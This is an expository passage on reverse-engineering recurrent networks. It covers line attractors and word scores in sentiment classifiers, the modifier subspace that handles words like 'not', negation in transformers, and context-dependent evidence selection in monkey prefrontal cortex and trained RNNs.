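The linearized update from the first section also gives the network's response to a whole review. Let x(t) be the word that the network reads in the step leading to h(t). If the state starts at the fixed point, the first word leaves J_inp x(1). The second step multiplies this by J_rec and adds the second word, which gives J_rec J_inp x(1) + J_inp x(2). After T words,

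Δh(T) = Σ J_rec^(T−t) J_inp x(t)

where the sum runs over all the words. Each word has its own term, and no term contains two words. In the linear approximation, then, one word can't change the effect of another.

The power of J_rec is easy to compute from its eigenvectors. Let R be the matrix whose columns are the right eigenvectors, L the matrix whose rows are the left eigenvectors, and Λ the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. With the usual scaling L is the inverse of R, and J_rec = RΛL. Squaring this gives RΛLRΛL, and because LR is the identity matrix, the middle cancels and leaves RΛ²L. The same happens for every further multiplication, so J_rec^k = RΛ^k L. A word with k more words after it therefore leaves

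Σ λ_a^k r_a (ℓ_a · J_inp x)

in the final state, which is the formula from the first section, summed over the modes a. If k is large, only the slowest mode matters, and because its eigenvalue λ₁ is close to 1, what remains is about r₁ (ℓ₁ · J_inp x). The readout converts this into a contribution to the answer:

score(x) = (w · r₁)(ℓ₁ · J_inp x)

Each word has a fixed score, wherever it appears in the review. A bag-of-words model, one of the oldest methods for classifying text, also gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights, ignoring word order. If a network's line attractor were perfectly straight and stable, with the same Jacobians everywhere along it, the network would be a bag-of-words model that reads one word at a time.

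To test whether the LSTM assigns scores this way, the researchers trained a separate bag-of-words classifier and took from it 100 words with strongly positive weights, 100 with strongly negative weights and 100 with weights near zero. For each word they computed the immediate push, J_inp x. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions, and neutral words pushed it much less.

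The dot product of each push with ℓ₁, the selection vector, gives the part of the push that lasts. This part was close to zero for neutral words and large for positive and negative words, with opposite signs. The pattern held at all the fixed points, so "great" counts in favour of a restaurant whether the review so far has been positive or negative.

The word list comes from a different model, so the LSTM would not necessarily sort the words in the same way. However, the list consists of the clearest positive and negative words, so it probably leaves out a word like "cheap", which can be praise or a complaint. The plots across fixed points show averages over each group of 100 words, which can hide single words that the network treats differently.

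The lasting push goes along the line only if r₁ points in the same direction as m. To test this, the researchers measured the overlap between r₁ and m at every fixed point and compared it with the overlap between m and random directions. Two random directions in a hundred-dimensional space have an overlap of only about 0.1. The overlap between r₁ and m was high at the fixed points, well above this chance level.

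This last result follows from the geometry if the slow points form a true continuum. Let h*(s) be a smooth curve of fixed points, with s the position along it. Then F(h*(s)) = h*(s) for every s, and differentiating both sides with respect to s gives

J_rec · dh*/ds = dh*/ds

The direction of the curve is thus a right eigenvector of J_rec with an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Establishing that the fixed points form a smooth curve is enough to show that there is a marginal mode pointing along it. For slow points the equation holds approximately, provided that their remaining speed changes little from one point to the next.

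The agreement between r₁ and m is therefore a good check that the 500 points belong to one continuous line, but it shouldn't count as a separate discovery. The left eigenvector adds new information because it shows which inputs move the state along the line, which the line's geometry doesn't determine. The network could have had a line attractor that responded to word length, so its response to sentiment is what connects the line to the task.

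### A review with one "great" and one "awful"

Take a review of 175 tokens in which "great" is token 5, "awful" is token 170 and everything else is neutral. Let the two words have scores of +1 and −1. At the end, "great" has been in the state for 170 steps and "awful" for 5, so the total is λ^170 − λ^5:

| | Eigenvalue 1 | Eigenvalue 0.999 | Eigenvalue 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great" at token 5 | +1 | +0.84 | +0.18 |
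| "awful" at token 170 | −1 | −0.995 | −0.95 |
| Total | 0 | −0.15 | −0.77 |

With an eigenvalue of 1, the positive and negative words cancel, so the rest of the review determines the result. With 0.999, which corresponds to the LSTM's slowest mode, the review comes out slightly negative because the negative word came later, and with 0.99 it comes out clearly negative. Swapping the two words would make these negative totals positive. An imperfect line attractor is therefore sensitive to word order, but only in that later words count for more.

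At 0.99, it takes more than five words like "great" at the start of the review to outweigh one "awful" near the end, while at 0.999 two are enough. The 0.99 column describes two modes the network actually has, with time constants of about 100 tokens. If these modes also feed the readout, the network's answer combines a total over the whole review with totals that give more weight to its later part.

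Real networks deviate from this arithmetic at both ends of the review. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, the 2020 follow-up, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo examined a GRU trained on Yelp and found that its learned initial state lies far from the line, where the network responds more strongly to words with a clear sentiment. They also found that such a word's effect on the readout starts out larger than its lasting value and takes around 50 tokens to settle. In the example, "great" at token 5 may therefore count for more than 1 at first, and "awful" still has most of its temporary extra effect when the review ends five tokens later. The derivation above leaves out the stronger response near the initial state because it assumes that the network starts at a fixed point.

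### The other eleven networks

Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated the analysis for every combination of architecture and dataset. They found much the same arrangement in nearly all the networks, with a curve of slow points, a slow mode along it, and a selection vector that separates positive from negative words. They describe the mechanism as near-universal, but testing that claim would take more networks. They analyzed twelve, each the best of its kind on a validation set, so their results can't show how often less successful training runs produce a different mechanism.

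The vanilla network trained on Yelp is an exception. Its states show an unstable oscillation, which the researchers describe as another solution to the task. In a linearized network, an unstable oscillation means a pair of complex eigenvalues that make the state spiral outwards, as in the sine generator. A line of fixed points with such a pair wouldn't attract nearby states, so it wouldn't be a line attractor. The network still classified 92.96% of the test reviews correctly, about three percentage points below the best gated network. Evidently, a network can get above 90% on this task without keeping a stable position on an attracting line.

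The networks that do have a line also differ in how cleanly they separate positive from negative words. The reviewer quoted above noticed that the LSTM trained on IMDB separates them differently from the other networks, and that on the Stanford sentences, whichever of the LSTM and the vanilla network separates them more cleanly is the less accurate. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, but if accuracy depended only on the line, one would expect the network with the cleaner separation to be more accurate.

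### How much of the network the line explains

In slides for a 2020 talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference, the researchers claimed that approximate line attractor dynamics explain most of the network's performance. The most direct test is to replace the network with its linear description and see how well the description classifies reviews.

The linear approximation predicts a single step fairly well. At each word of a test review, the researchers took the LSTM's true state, found the nearest fixed point and used the linear equation for that point to predict the next state. The prediction missed by about 10% of the length of the state. This error is hard to judge because a single word may move the state by only a small fraction of its length, in which case the error could be as large as the movement itself. It would be useful to compare it with the error from predicting that the state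 doesn't move.

Over many steps the errors accumulate and the predicted states diverge from the real ones. When the linearized LSTM processed whole reviews, it classified them much less accurately than the original LSTM did.

A line attractor is especially hard to approximate this way because errors along the line accumulate, as noise does. After 175 steps, the total error is about 13 times as large as a single error if the errors are independent, and up to 175 times as large if they all have the same sign.

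A linear model trained on the reviews from scratch came within about 3% of the LSTM. The linearized LSTM therefore fails because it approximates the LSTM poorly, not because linear systems are too weak for the task. The line attractor can still describe the kind of computation the network performs, but the linearized equations can't replace the network, and nobody could use them to predict how it will classify a particular review.

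Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, attribute this to the accumulation of errors and to the difficulty of knowing which fixed point to linearize around. Choosing the nearest one is common but only a convention. They also note that the theorem that a nonlinear system behaves like its linearization near a fixed point assumes that every mode clearly grows or decays, which the slow mode of a line attractor does not. They add that this has rarely caused trouble in practice.

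They address this by training the recurrent network together with its own linear approximation. An auxiliary network supplies a fixed point to linearize around for each state, and the training penalizes any difference between the two systems. On two artificial tasks, the approximation then followed the network through whole trials without diverging. They didn't try it on sentiment. The penalty also affects the recurrent network itself. On the three-bit memory task, the jointly trained network had eight marginally stable points, a different arrangement from the one in a GRU that they trained normally. Retraining an existing classifier this way could therefore change the mechanism an analyst wants to understand.

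The bag-of-words model's accuracy offers another way to examine the claim. The model only adds up scores, with weights tuned for that purpose, so it gives an estimate of how accurate a network could be if it did the same. The table shows test accuracy in percent. The first three columns of figures are from the 2019 study, and the last is from new models trained on IMDB for the 2020 follow-up.

| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford sentences | IMDB, 2020 |
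|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37 | 88.53 | 79.74 | 89.47 |
| Vanilla | 92.96 | 87.08 | 78.09 | 89.55 |
| Update-gate | 95.67 | 87.96 | 77.74 | 89.43 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 86.86 | 80.25 | 89.63 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 86.93 | 80.09 | 91.59 |

These scores are now historical because fine-tuned transformers and prompted large language models have taken over the task. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) measured 93 to 95% on IMDB for fine-tuned transformers and a little over 96% for prompted large language models. Recurrence is still used in other forms, including the state-space models that *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) discusses. The eigenvalues in these models are parameters of the architecture, so designers can set how long a mode lasts instead of searching for it after training.

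On Yelp, the table supports the claim from the talk, at least in one sense. If half of the reviews are favourable, guessing scores 50%, and the bag-of-words model, which simply sums word scores, achieves about 95% of the GRU's improvement over guessing. The support is weaker when measured by errors, because the bag-of-words model misclassifies 6.63% of the reviews and the GRU 4.16%, a reduction of more than a third. The line accounts for the reviews that are easy to classify, but most of the GRU's advantage over the bag-of-words model comes from something else.

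On IMDB in 2019, the bag-of-words model beat all four networks by 0.6 to 1.7 points. On the Stanford sentences it beat two and lost narrowly to the other two, but that test set has only about 2,000 sentences, so chance alone can shift a score by a point. The same reviewer remarked that the bag-of-words model isn't always worse than the networks. In their published reply to the reviewers at NeurIPS, where the paper appeared, the researchers agreed that it comes close, especially on the smaller datasets, and took this as further support for describing the networks with linear approximations.

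This argument is partly right, because if a network does no better than a sum of word scores, there is no extra performance for another mechanism to explain. However, equal accuracy doesn't show that two models work the same way. The vanilla network on Yelp, for example, oscillates but scores only 0.4 points below the bag-of-words model. The IMDB result also depended on the training. In 2020 the LSTM reached 91.59%, two points above a slightly improved bag-of-words model, and the other three networks were practically level with it. The 2019 networks probably hadn't learned as much from the IMDB reviews as their architectures allow.

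A sum of word scores ignores word order, and the 2020 follow-up measured how much order matters by shuffling the words of each Yelp test review. The GRU's accuracy fell by about four points, to roughly the level of the bag-of-words model. The other gated networks lost a similar amount, while the vanilla network lost almost nothing. Some of the loss may have occurred because shuffled reviews are unlike the training text. Still, the GRU's drop is larger than its lead over the bag-of-words model, so word order could account for the whole lead.

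In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues wrote that the gated networks might have a mechanism for pairs such as "not bad", which a line attractor alone would treat as one neutral word and one negative word. When a reviewer asked to see what the network does with such a pair, they replied that preliminary tests suggested it handled "not" correctly, but that they did not yet know how.

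## How words such as "not" act by leaving the line

Shuffling the words in Yelp reviews lowers the GRU's accuracy by about four points, so the network must use word order. The linear description can't account for "not bad", because "not" changes the effect of "bad" and the description has no term that depends on both words. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo looked for this interaction in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*. They distinguish valence words, such as "awful", which carry sentiment themselves, from modifier words, such as "not" and "extremely", which change the effect of later words.

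### An artificial language

They began with an invented language in which they knew the correct score after every word. It has five valence words worth −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, comparable to "awful", "bad", "the", "good" and "awesome". An intensifier, "extremely", doubles the value of the next word, and a negator, "not", flips the sign of the next four. They trained a GRU to read reviews in this language and output the running total after every word. For example, "good" adds 1, "extremely good" adds 2, and "not the the good" subtracts 1. Each review had 50 words in random order, except that two negators never came within four words of each other and two intensifiers were never adjacent.

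The trained network has a line attractor, and valence words move the state along it. Modifiers push the state off the line, and it stays off for one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not". The input Jacobian is different away from the line, so the same word moves the state differently there.

A model with two numbers shows how this can work. It is much simpler than the trained network. Let c be the position along the line and m the distance from it:

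c(t+1) = c(t) + (1 + m(t)) v(t)
m(t+1) = 0.7 m(t) + u(t)

Here v is the value of the current word, and u is −2 for "not", +1 for "extremely" and zero for all other words. Without modifiers, m stays at zero and the model simply adds up the word values. "Not" sets m to −2 and doesn't change c. If "good" comes next, it adds (1 − 2) × 1 = −1 to c. The factor 1 + m is the model's input Jacobian for c, which equals 1 on the line and −1 immediately after "not".

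Because m shrinks gradually, "not" weakens with distance. In this model, "not the good" contributes −0.4 and "not the the good" almost exactly zero. But the artificial language requires four equal flips and then none, which a single decaying mode can't produce. The GRU used a very fast mode for "extremely" and a pair of oscillating modes for "not". When the researchers removed the fast mode's component from the state, "extremely" no longer affected "bad". Removing the oscillating pair likewise eliminated the effect of "not" in "not the the bad".

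They also checked that the input Jacobian accounts for the altered effect. Write h_mod for the state just after a modifier. The output's response to the next word x should then be about

w · J_inp(h_mod) x

where w is the readout. On average, this prediction was about 92% of the size of the full network's response. The linearized LSTM of the previous section used the input Jacobian at the nearest fixed point instead, so it processed "bad" in much the same way after "not" as after "the". That must account for some of its errors.

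### Modifiers in the Yelp network

Nobody had marked the modifiers in the Yelp reviews, so the researchers used the change in the input Jacobian to detect them. They started the GRU at a point h* on the line, fed it one word, and calculated

ΔJ_inp = J_inp(h_mod) − J_inp(h*)

The size of this matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) measures how much the word changes the way the network processes what follows. The researchers computed it for the 10,000 most common words. A few words, including "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", had far larger values than the rest. The researchers kept every word with a value above 0.1, a threshold they describe as arbitrary but unimportant for the results.

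Less obvious words on the list include "zero", "two", "poisoning" and "worst". Numbers make sense in reviews that mention "two stars". "Worst" carries sentiment itself, so a word can apparently move the state along the line and off it at the same time.

The size of the change doesn't tell us what a modifier does. For that, the researchers calculated what they call a barcode, which lists how much the modifier shifts the output's response to each of 200 valence words:

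barcode(x) = w · ΔJ_inp x

Half of these words are positive and half negative, again chosen with a bag-of-words model. The barcode of "the" is close to zero for all of them. The barcode of "extremely" is positive for positive words and negative for negative ones, so "extremely" strengthens both. The barcode of "not" has the opposite pattern.

The barcode of a word such as "not" contains shifts that are added to other words' ordinary scores. If "bad" scores −1 and the barcode of "not" shifts it by +1.5, "not bad" scores +0.5. Another negative word may get a different shift. Older systems often multiplied the score by −1 instead, but the researchers note that earlier linguistic work had also found that addition describes negation better.

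They next collected the states that follow each modifier and applied principal component analysis to them, keeping the result perpendicular to the line. Two directions account for 96.2% of the variance, so the modifiers act almost entirely within a plane, which the researchers call the modifier subspace. Negators and intensifiers lie in different parts of this plane.

After a modifier, the state returns to the line within about 5 to 10 tokens. The displacement decays with a mean time constant of 2.6 tokens in the first direction of the subspace and 4.3 in the second. In numbers:

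| Tokens after the modifier | Left in the first direction | Left in the second direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 79% |
| 3 | 32% | 50% |
| 5 | 15% | 31% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% |

The barcodes of the two directions are similar, so the directions probably differ mainly in how long their effects last. The exception is "stars", which the first direction affects strongly and the second hardly at all. "Zero" and "five" push the state only in the first direction. This suits phrases like "five stars", in which the modifier comes right before the word it affects.

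The researchers write in one place that modifier effects last for tens of tokens and in another that they last a few words. Their time constants support a few words, and human judgments of how far a modifier reaches roughly agree. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Role of Amplifiers, Downtoners, and Negations*, Strohm and Klinger (2018) annotated 1,000 tweets by hand and compared several ways of predicting which emotion words a modifier affects. The simplest method worked best. It assumes that a modifier affects the next two words unless punctuation or a word like "but" intervenes. Strohm and Klinger had expected a longer reach because an earlier study of negation on Twitter had found an average of 3.8 words.

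The line attractor is easy to see in the top two principal components of the network's activity, but the modifier subspace doesn't show up there. It contributes little variance because most words aren't modifiers and the displacements fade quickly. A plot of those two components can therefore give a convincing picture of the network without showing how it handles "not". The researchers found the modifier subspace only because they searched for changes in the input Jacobian.

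### A term that contains two words

The researchers summarized the mechanism in one formula. It starts with the input Jacobian on the line and adds a few corrections:

J_inp(h_mod) ≈ J_inp(h*) + Σ ((h_mod − h*) · m_p) A_p

The sum runs over p from 1 to P. Each m_p is a direction in the state space, and the dot product measures how far the modifier has pushed the state in that direction. Each A_p is a fixed matrix that gives the change in the network's response to every word per unit of that push. As the state returns to the line, the dot products shrink to zero, leaving only the ordinary Jacobian.

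Multiplying the formula by the next word x and by the readout gives

w · J_inp(h*) x + Σ ((h_mod − h*) · m_p) (w · A_p x)

The first part is the word's ordinary score. In every other part, a number set by the modifier multiplies a number set by the next word, an interaction the linear description lacks. The formula is called bilinear because it is linear in the displacement and the next word separately. In the two-number model, the bilinear part is the product m(t) v(t).

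The formula captures 83% of the variance in the input Jacobian across the modifier words with one correction, 96% with two and 98% with three. The researchers estimated the directions and matrices from these same words, so the percentages measure how compactly the formula describes known modifiers, not how well it would predict new ones.

Later work has built such products into networks from the start. *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks in which the current input determines the matrix that multiplies the state. These networks can simulate any finite state machine, a device that switches among a fixed number of states according to its inputs.

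### Removing the subspace

The evidence so far is descriptive. To test whether the GRU depends on the subspace, the researchers ran it on reviews and deleted the state's component in the subspace after every word. They used three directions to define the subspace for this test, one more than in their main description.

The first test used three short reviews: "This movie is awesome. I like it.", a version with "not" and "don't", and a version with "extremely" and "definitely". The intact GRU gives them clearly different scores. With the subspace deleted, the scores nearly coincide, but the network still treats "awesome" and "like" as positive. Over the whole test set, deleting the subspace lowers accuracy about as much as shuffling the words does, while deleting three random directions has a negligible effect.

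The random control is weak because the network's activity occupies only a few of its roughly 200 or more dimensions, so three random directions contain very little of it. A stricter control would delete directions with as much activity as the modifier subspace. The selective damage is better evidence, since deleting something generally important should have disrupted the counting too. The match with the shuffling result suggests that most of the network's use of word order depends on the subspace, although deleting the subspace and shuffling the words may cause errors on different reviews.

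The network also uses the subspace at the start of a review. The barcode of its learned initial state resembles that of "extremely", which explains why the first words count more. When the researchers removed the initial state's component in the two-dimensional subspace, accuracy fell by 0.17 percentage points on the test set (68 of about 40,000 reviews) and by 0.23 points on the training set (1,150 reviews). Removing its component in a random plane made no difference.

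The last words carry extra weight for a different reason, which is that valence words temporarily affect the readout. The researchers traced this effect to two modes with time constants of about 20 and 7 tokens. The linear description can account for it because no word changes the effect of another here.

To remove the end effect, they added 50 padding tokens to every review, which gave the temporary effects time to fade. Test accuracy fell by 0.05 percentage points, a net loss of 20 reviews out of 40,000, which could be chance. Training accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, or 1,000 reviews. This larger loss suggests that the end effect helps mostly with reviews the network has already seen.

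### A readable model that does almost as well

The strongest test was to build the mechanism into a bag-of-words model and train it from scratch. In the simplest version with modifiers, each of 400 modifier words has a strength α and a time constant τ. If s is the number of tokens since the modifier, it changes the weight of the current word by a factor of

1 + α e^(−s/τ)

and the contributions of several modifiers add up. This is essentially the two-number model with learned values. A more flexible version gives words separate weights for use after a modifier, as the barcodes suggest. Other versions treat the beginning and end of the review as modifiers.

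The table shows test accuracy in percent. The number of extra parameters is calculated assuming a vocabulary of 90,000 words. The fourth column shows what share of the 2.27-point gap between bag-of-words and the GRU on Yelp each model closes.

| Model | Extra parameters | Yelp | Gap closed | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0 | 93.57 | 0% | 89.47 |
| Beginning and end, same weights | 4 | 93.99 | 19% | 89.57 |
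| Beginning and end, separate weights | about 180,000 | 94.37 | 35% | 89.60 |
| Modifiers, same weights | 800 | 94.76 | 52% | 89.90 |
| Modifiers, separate weights | about 271,000 | 95.40 | 81% | 90.68 |
| Modifiers, beginning and end, separate weights | about 451,000 | 95.63 | 91% | 90.75 |
| GRU | | 95.84 | 100% | 89.63 |

The version with 800 extra parameters is at least as impressive as the 91% the researchers emphasize. It adds a strength and a duration for each modifier but no new word weights, and it closes half the gap. The full model has about six times as many parameters as the bag-of-words model, so some of its improvement could come from flexibility alone. However, the model may be less flexible than its printed formula suggests. The formula lists three sets of separate weights for use after modifiers but applies the same strengths and time constants to all three, which makes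 them mathematically equivalent to one set.

The result shows that counting with fading modifiers is enough to produce most of the GRU's advantage. It doesn't show that the GRU works this way, because the readable model learned its weights from the labels rather than from the network, and a different kind of model reaches the same accuracy. In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) trained a linear classifier on counts of the 500,000 most frequent phrases of up to five words. It scored 95.64% on Yelp reviews, on a slightly different split of the data. This classifier has no modifiers and treats "not bad" as another item with its own weight. The evidence that the GRU uses modifiers therefore comes from the deletion experiments, and the readable model adds that the mechanism is powerful enough to explain the size of the effect.

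Comparing the answers review by review would be more informative than comparing overall accuracy. "Not very good" would be a useful test case. In the two-number model, "not" sets m to −2, "very" (with the same strength as "extremely") brings it to −0.4, and "good" then contributes +0.6, which has the wrong sign. The trained versions can learn better strengths, but they still add modifiers together, so "very" can't both strengthen "good" in "very good" and weaken it in "not very good".

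The model recovers more of some networks' advantage than others'. On IMDB, the full model beats the GRU by more than a point but closes only 60% of the gap to the LSTM, which scored 91.59%. On Yelp, word order can provide more accuracy than the GRU achieved. A convolutional network, which scans a text for short patterns of words, had an error rate of 2.90% on Yelp reviews in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization* (2016), compared with 4.16% for the GRU.

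### Negation in other networks

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo repeated their main analysis on an LSTM and found a similar modifier subspace, with similar barcodes. The update-gate network also handles modifiers. The vanilla network has no clear modifier subspace and gives "awesome" nearly the same score after "not" as after "extremely", which is consistent with the finding that shuffling the words has little effect on it. The researchers suspect this is because vanilla networks are too hard to train, since they could in principle implement the same mechanism.

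In some tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic, learning how "not" changes the meaning of other words helps a network little, because an article that contains "not football" is probably still about sport. When Aitken and colleagues trained networks on this task, each word moved the state by a similar amount wherever it appeared in the article, and word order mattered little.

Unlike recurrent networks, transformers keep a separate vector for every word and use attention to copy information between positions, so "not" can affect later words without leaving a fading trace in a single shared state. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", mainly in two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Early layers copy information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". Middle layers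 then pass a representation of the whole negated phrase to the end of the prompt, where it promotes answers like "mammal". The same layers suppress the negated concept, but more weakly.

A network can have such a mechanism and still get the answer wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested six models on prompts with two possible answers. The models chose correctly for 92 to 97% of the ordinary prompts but only 45 to 58% of the negated ones. Yet adding the negation shifted their preference in the right direction in at least 95% of cases. Attention in later layers often overrode this shift by promoting words associated with the negated concept, so a model might complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". When the researchers blocked attention to most of the prompt in those layers, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to between 64 and 69%.

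## How a context cue selects what is added up

In the sentiment networks, "not" changes the effect of the next few words. A cue can also change what counts as evidence throughout a trial. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues trained two macaque monkeys, A and F, to judge either the main direction of motion or the main colour of a cloud of moving red and green dots, shown for 0.75 seconds. The shape and colour of the fixation point indicated which judgment each trial required. After a delay, the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets.

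Motion and colour varied independently, each with three strengths in either direction, which gave 36 kinds of stimulus. The same dots could require opposite answers under the two cues. The weaker signals were noisy, so a monkey could improve its answer by adding up evidence over time. Over about 287,000 trials, both monkeys relied mainly on the cued feature, and the other feature only weakly affected their choices.

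### What the recordings ruled out

The brain might filter out the irrelevant feature before it reaches the area that adds up the evidence. To test this, Mante and colleagues recorded in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps to select eye movements. They made 388 recordings of single neurons and 1,014 that mixed the activity of several neurons. Most of these came from different sessions, so they averaged each recording over trials of the same kind and combined the averages into an artificial population. They then reduced the population's activity to 12 principal components and used regression to find four perpendicular axes within them, for choice, motion, colour and context.

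While the dots were visible, the population's state moved along the choice axis toward one end or the other. Motion evidence also pushed the state away from the choice axis, along the motion axis, and stronger motion pushed it further. Colour evidence did the same along the colour axis. By the time the dots disappeared, the state had returned close to the choice axis but kept its position along it. Displacement away from the choice axis therefore seems to reflect momentary evidence, and position along the choice axis seems to reflect the running total of that evidence.

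In monkey A, the bends also appeared for the irrelevant feature. Strong irrelevant motion produced a larger bend than medium-strength relevant motion did, yet only the relevant motion had much effect on the monkey's choices. A filter that only weakens irrelevant signals can't easily explain this.

The researchers also considered whether the cue rotates the input axis or the choice axis, so that an input points along the choice axis only when it is relevant. Both axes kept nearly the same direction under the two cues, and the motion axis overlapped little with the choice axis even when motion was relevant. The motion results from monkey F were consistent with this, but that monkey's colour and choice signals were so similar that the researchers could not determine whether colour was filtered out early.

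### One line for each cue

To find a mechanism that would fit these results, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a version of the task. It received a noisy motion signal, a noisy colour signal and two context inputs, one of which was on during each trial. At the end of the trial, its output had to be +1 or −1, depending on the relevant signal. The irrelevant signal entered the network at full strength.

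The researchers then searched for fixed points with the motion and colour signals off and one context input on. They found one approximate line attractor for each cue. The two lines lie in different parts of the state space and never exist at the same time, because switching the cue changes the network's dynamics. Each line has a stable point at each end, one for each answer, so the running total has an upper and a lower limit.

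The trained network reproduced the main features of the recordings, including the bends for irrelevant evidence. However, its bends last as long as the input does, whereas those in the monkeys fade earlier. Mante and colleagues suggest that this happens because the inputs to the prefrontal cortex weaken once the monkey has decided. The comparison was qualitative because they trained the network on the task, not on the recordings.

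### Why an irrelevant pulse leaves no trace

To see how the network selects evidence, the researchers placed its state at a fixed point and gave the network a one-millisecond pulse of motion or colour. A motion pulse pushed the state a similar distance along the line under both cues. As the state settled, it moved further along the line if motion was relevant, but returned to about where it had started if motion was irrelevant.

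The two-unit network from the first section can do the same with one change. It works as before under the motion cue, but under the colour cue, unit 1 loses half of unit 2's value at each step instead of gaining it. The line of fixed points runs along the horizontal axis in both cases, but the selection vector changes from (1, 1) to (1, −1).

Suppose a motion pulse is (1, 1) and a colour pulse is (1, −1), so either one immediately moves the state one unit along the line. Under the motion cue, a motion pulse takes the state from (1, 1) through (1.5, 0.5) and (1.75, 0.25) toward (2, 0). Under the colour cue, the same pulse takes it from (1, 1) through (0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25) toward (0, 0).

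If s is the selection vector and i the immediate push that a pulse gives the state, the lasting movement along the line is s · i:

| | Motion cue, s = (1, 1) | Colour cue, s = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Motion pulse, i = (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Colour pulse, i = (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |

Suppose a trial contains three motion pulses favouring the right-hand target and five colour pulses favouring the left. Counting right as positive, the state ends at +6 under the motion cue and at −10 under the colour cue. The irrelevant pulses enter the network at full strength in both cases, but their effect dies out because they are perpendicular to the selection vector.

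With symmetric weights this mechanism would fail, because the selection vector would point along the line, which has the same direction under both cues.

The two-unit example changes a connection by hand. In a trained network, the weights stay fixed, and the context input instead moves each unit to a different part of its response curve. The steeper the curve is at that point, the more strongly the unit passes on small changes in its input. The same weights therefore give a different Jacobian under each cue.

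In the trained network, the selection vector was aligned with the relevant input and perpendicular to the irrelevant one at every fixed point, so selection worked along the whole line. Selection can also work without a line of fixed points. A network that Mante and colleagues trained only on strong, noise-free signals had a saddle point between two stable points, and it selected its inputs in the same way.

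### Three ways to change the effect of a pulse

A cue can change s · i by changing the selection vector s, the push i, or both. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) worked out how much each change contributes. Their co-authors include Mante and Sussillo, who helped make the original proposal that this paper partly revises.

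For one feature, such as motion, let s_rel and i_rel be the selection vector and push when the feature is relevant, and s_irr and i_irr the same quantities when it is irrelevant. Write s̄ and ī for the averages over the two contexts, and Δs and Δi for the differences, relevant minus irrelevant. Then

s_rel = s̄ + ½Δs and s_irr = s̄ − ½Δs

and likewise for i. Multiplying out gives

s_rel · i_rel = s̄ · ī + ½ s̄ · Δi + ½ Δs · ī + ¼ Δs · Δi

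s_irr · i_irr = s̄ · ī − ½ s̄ · Δi − ½ Δs · ī + ¼ Δs · Δi

The first and last terms are the same in both lines, so they cancel when the second line is subtracted from the first:

Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī

The identity is exact. Pagan and colleagues call Δs · ī selection-vector modulation because it comes from a change in the recurrent dynamics. The other term, s̄ · Δi, comes from a change in the input.

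They then split Δi into parts parallel and perpendicular to the line. Let ρ be a unit vector along the line, and scale the selection vector so that s · ρ = 1. The parallel part, (ρ · Δi)ρ, contributes ρ · Δi to s̄ · Δi, which is called direct input modulation. The perpendicular part contributes the rest, which is called indirect input modulation because it can move the state along the line only through the recurrent dynamics.

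The two-unit network can implement each mechanism without the others. In all three cases below, a relevant pulse has a lasting effect of 2 and an irrelevant one has none. The last three columns show how much the state's position along the line differs between the two cues immediately after the pulse, one step later and once the state has settled.

| Mechanism | s, relevant | s, irrelevant | i, relevant | i, irrelevant | At once | After one step | Finally |
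|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-vector modulation | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Indirect input modulation | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Direct input modulation | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Direct input modulation produces the full difference immediately after a pulse, while the other two mechanisms build it up gradually. When the mechanisms are mixed, the difference in position along the line is ρ · Δi immediately after the pulse, which is the direct contribution, and Δ(s · i) once the state has settled. The share of the final difference that appears immediately therefore equals the share of direct input modulation.

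The mechanisms also differ in where the cue could act. Selection-vector modulation has to happen in the area that adds up the evidence, since it changes that area's dynamics. Input modulation could happen in sensory areas or on the pathways leading out of them. An early filter that removes all irrelevant evidence (i_irr = 0) is a special case of input modulation and can be direct or indirect.

If none of the three contributions is negative, their percentages place every solution in a triangle, with a pure mechanism at each corner. This analysis assumes that the line has the same direction under both cues. Pagan and colleagues also extended it to lines that rotate between cues, which an earlier study had reported in the parietal cortex of monkeys. The extended analysis has four contributions, so the triangle becomes a tetrahedron.

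### Where trained networks fall

Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks, each with 100 units and different random starting weights, on a task with two features and a context cue. Most ended up near the selection-vector corner of the triangle. This broadly agrees with Mante and colleagues' conclusion from their network, but their earlier analysis could not have produced a different result.

The reason lies in the choice of coordinates. The state of such a network can be described by its units' firing rates, r, or by the total input each unit receives, x. The units turn input into firing rates through a nonlinear function g. Near a fixed point, let D be the diagonal matrix of the slopes of g, one for each unit. With W for the recurrent weights, u for the external input and τ for the time constant of the units, the linearized equations for small deviations under a steady input are

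τ dr/dt = −r + DWr + Du

τ dx/dt = −x + WDx + u

The cue changes D, which changes both the recurrent and input terms in the equation for r. In the equation for x, the input term is just u, so Δi is zero by construction and the whole effect of the cue counts as selection-vector modulation. Mante and colleagues used the equation for x.

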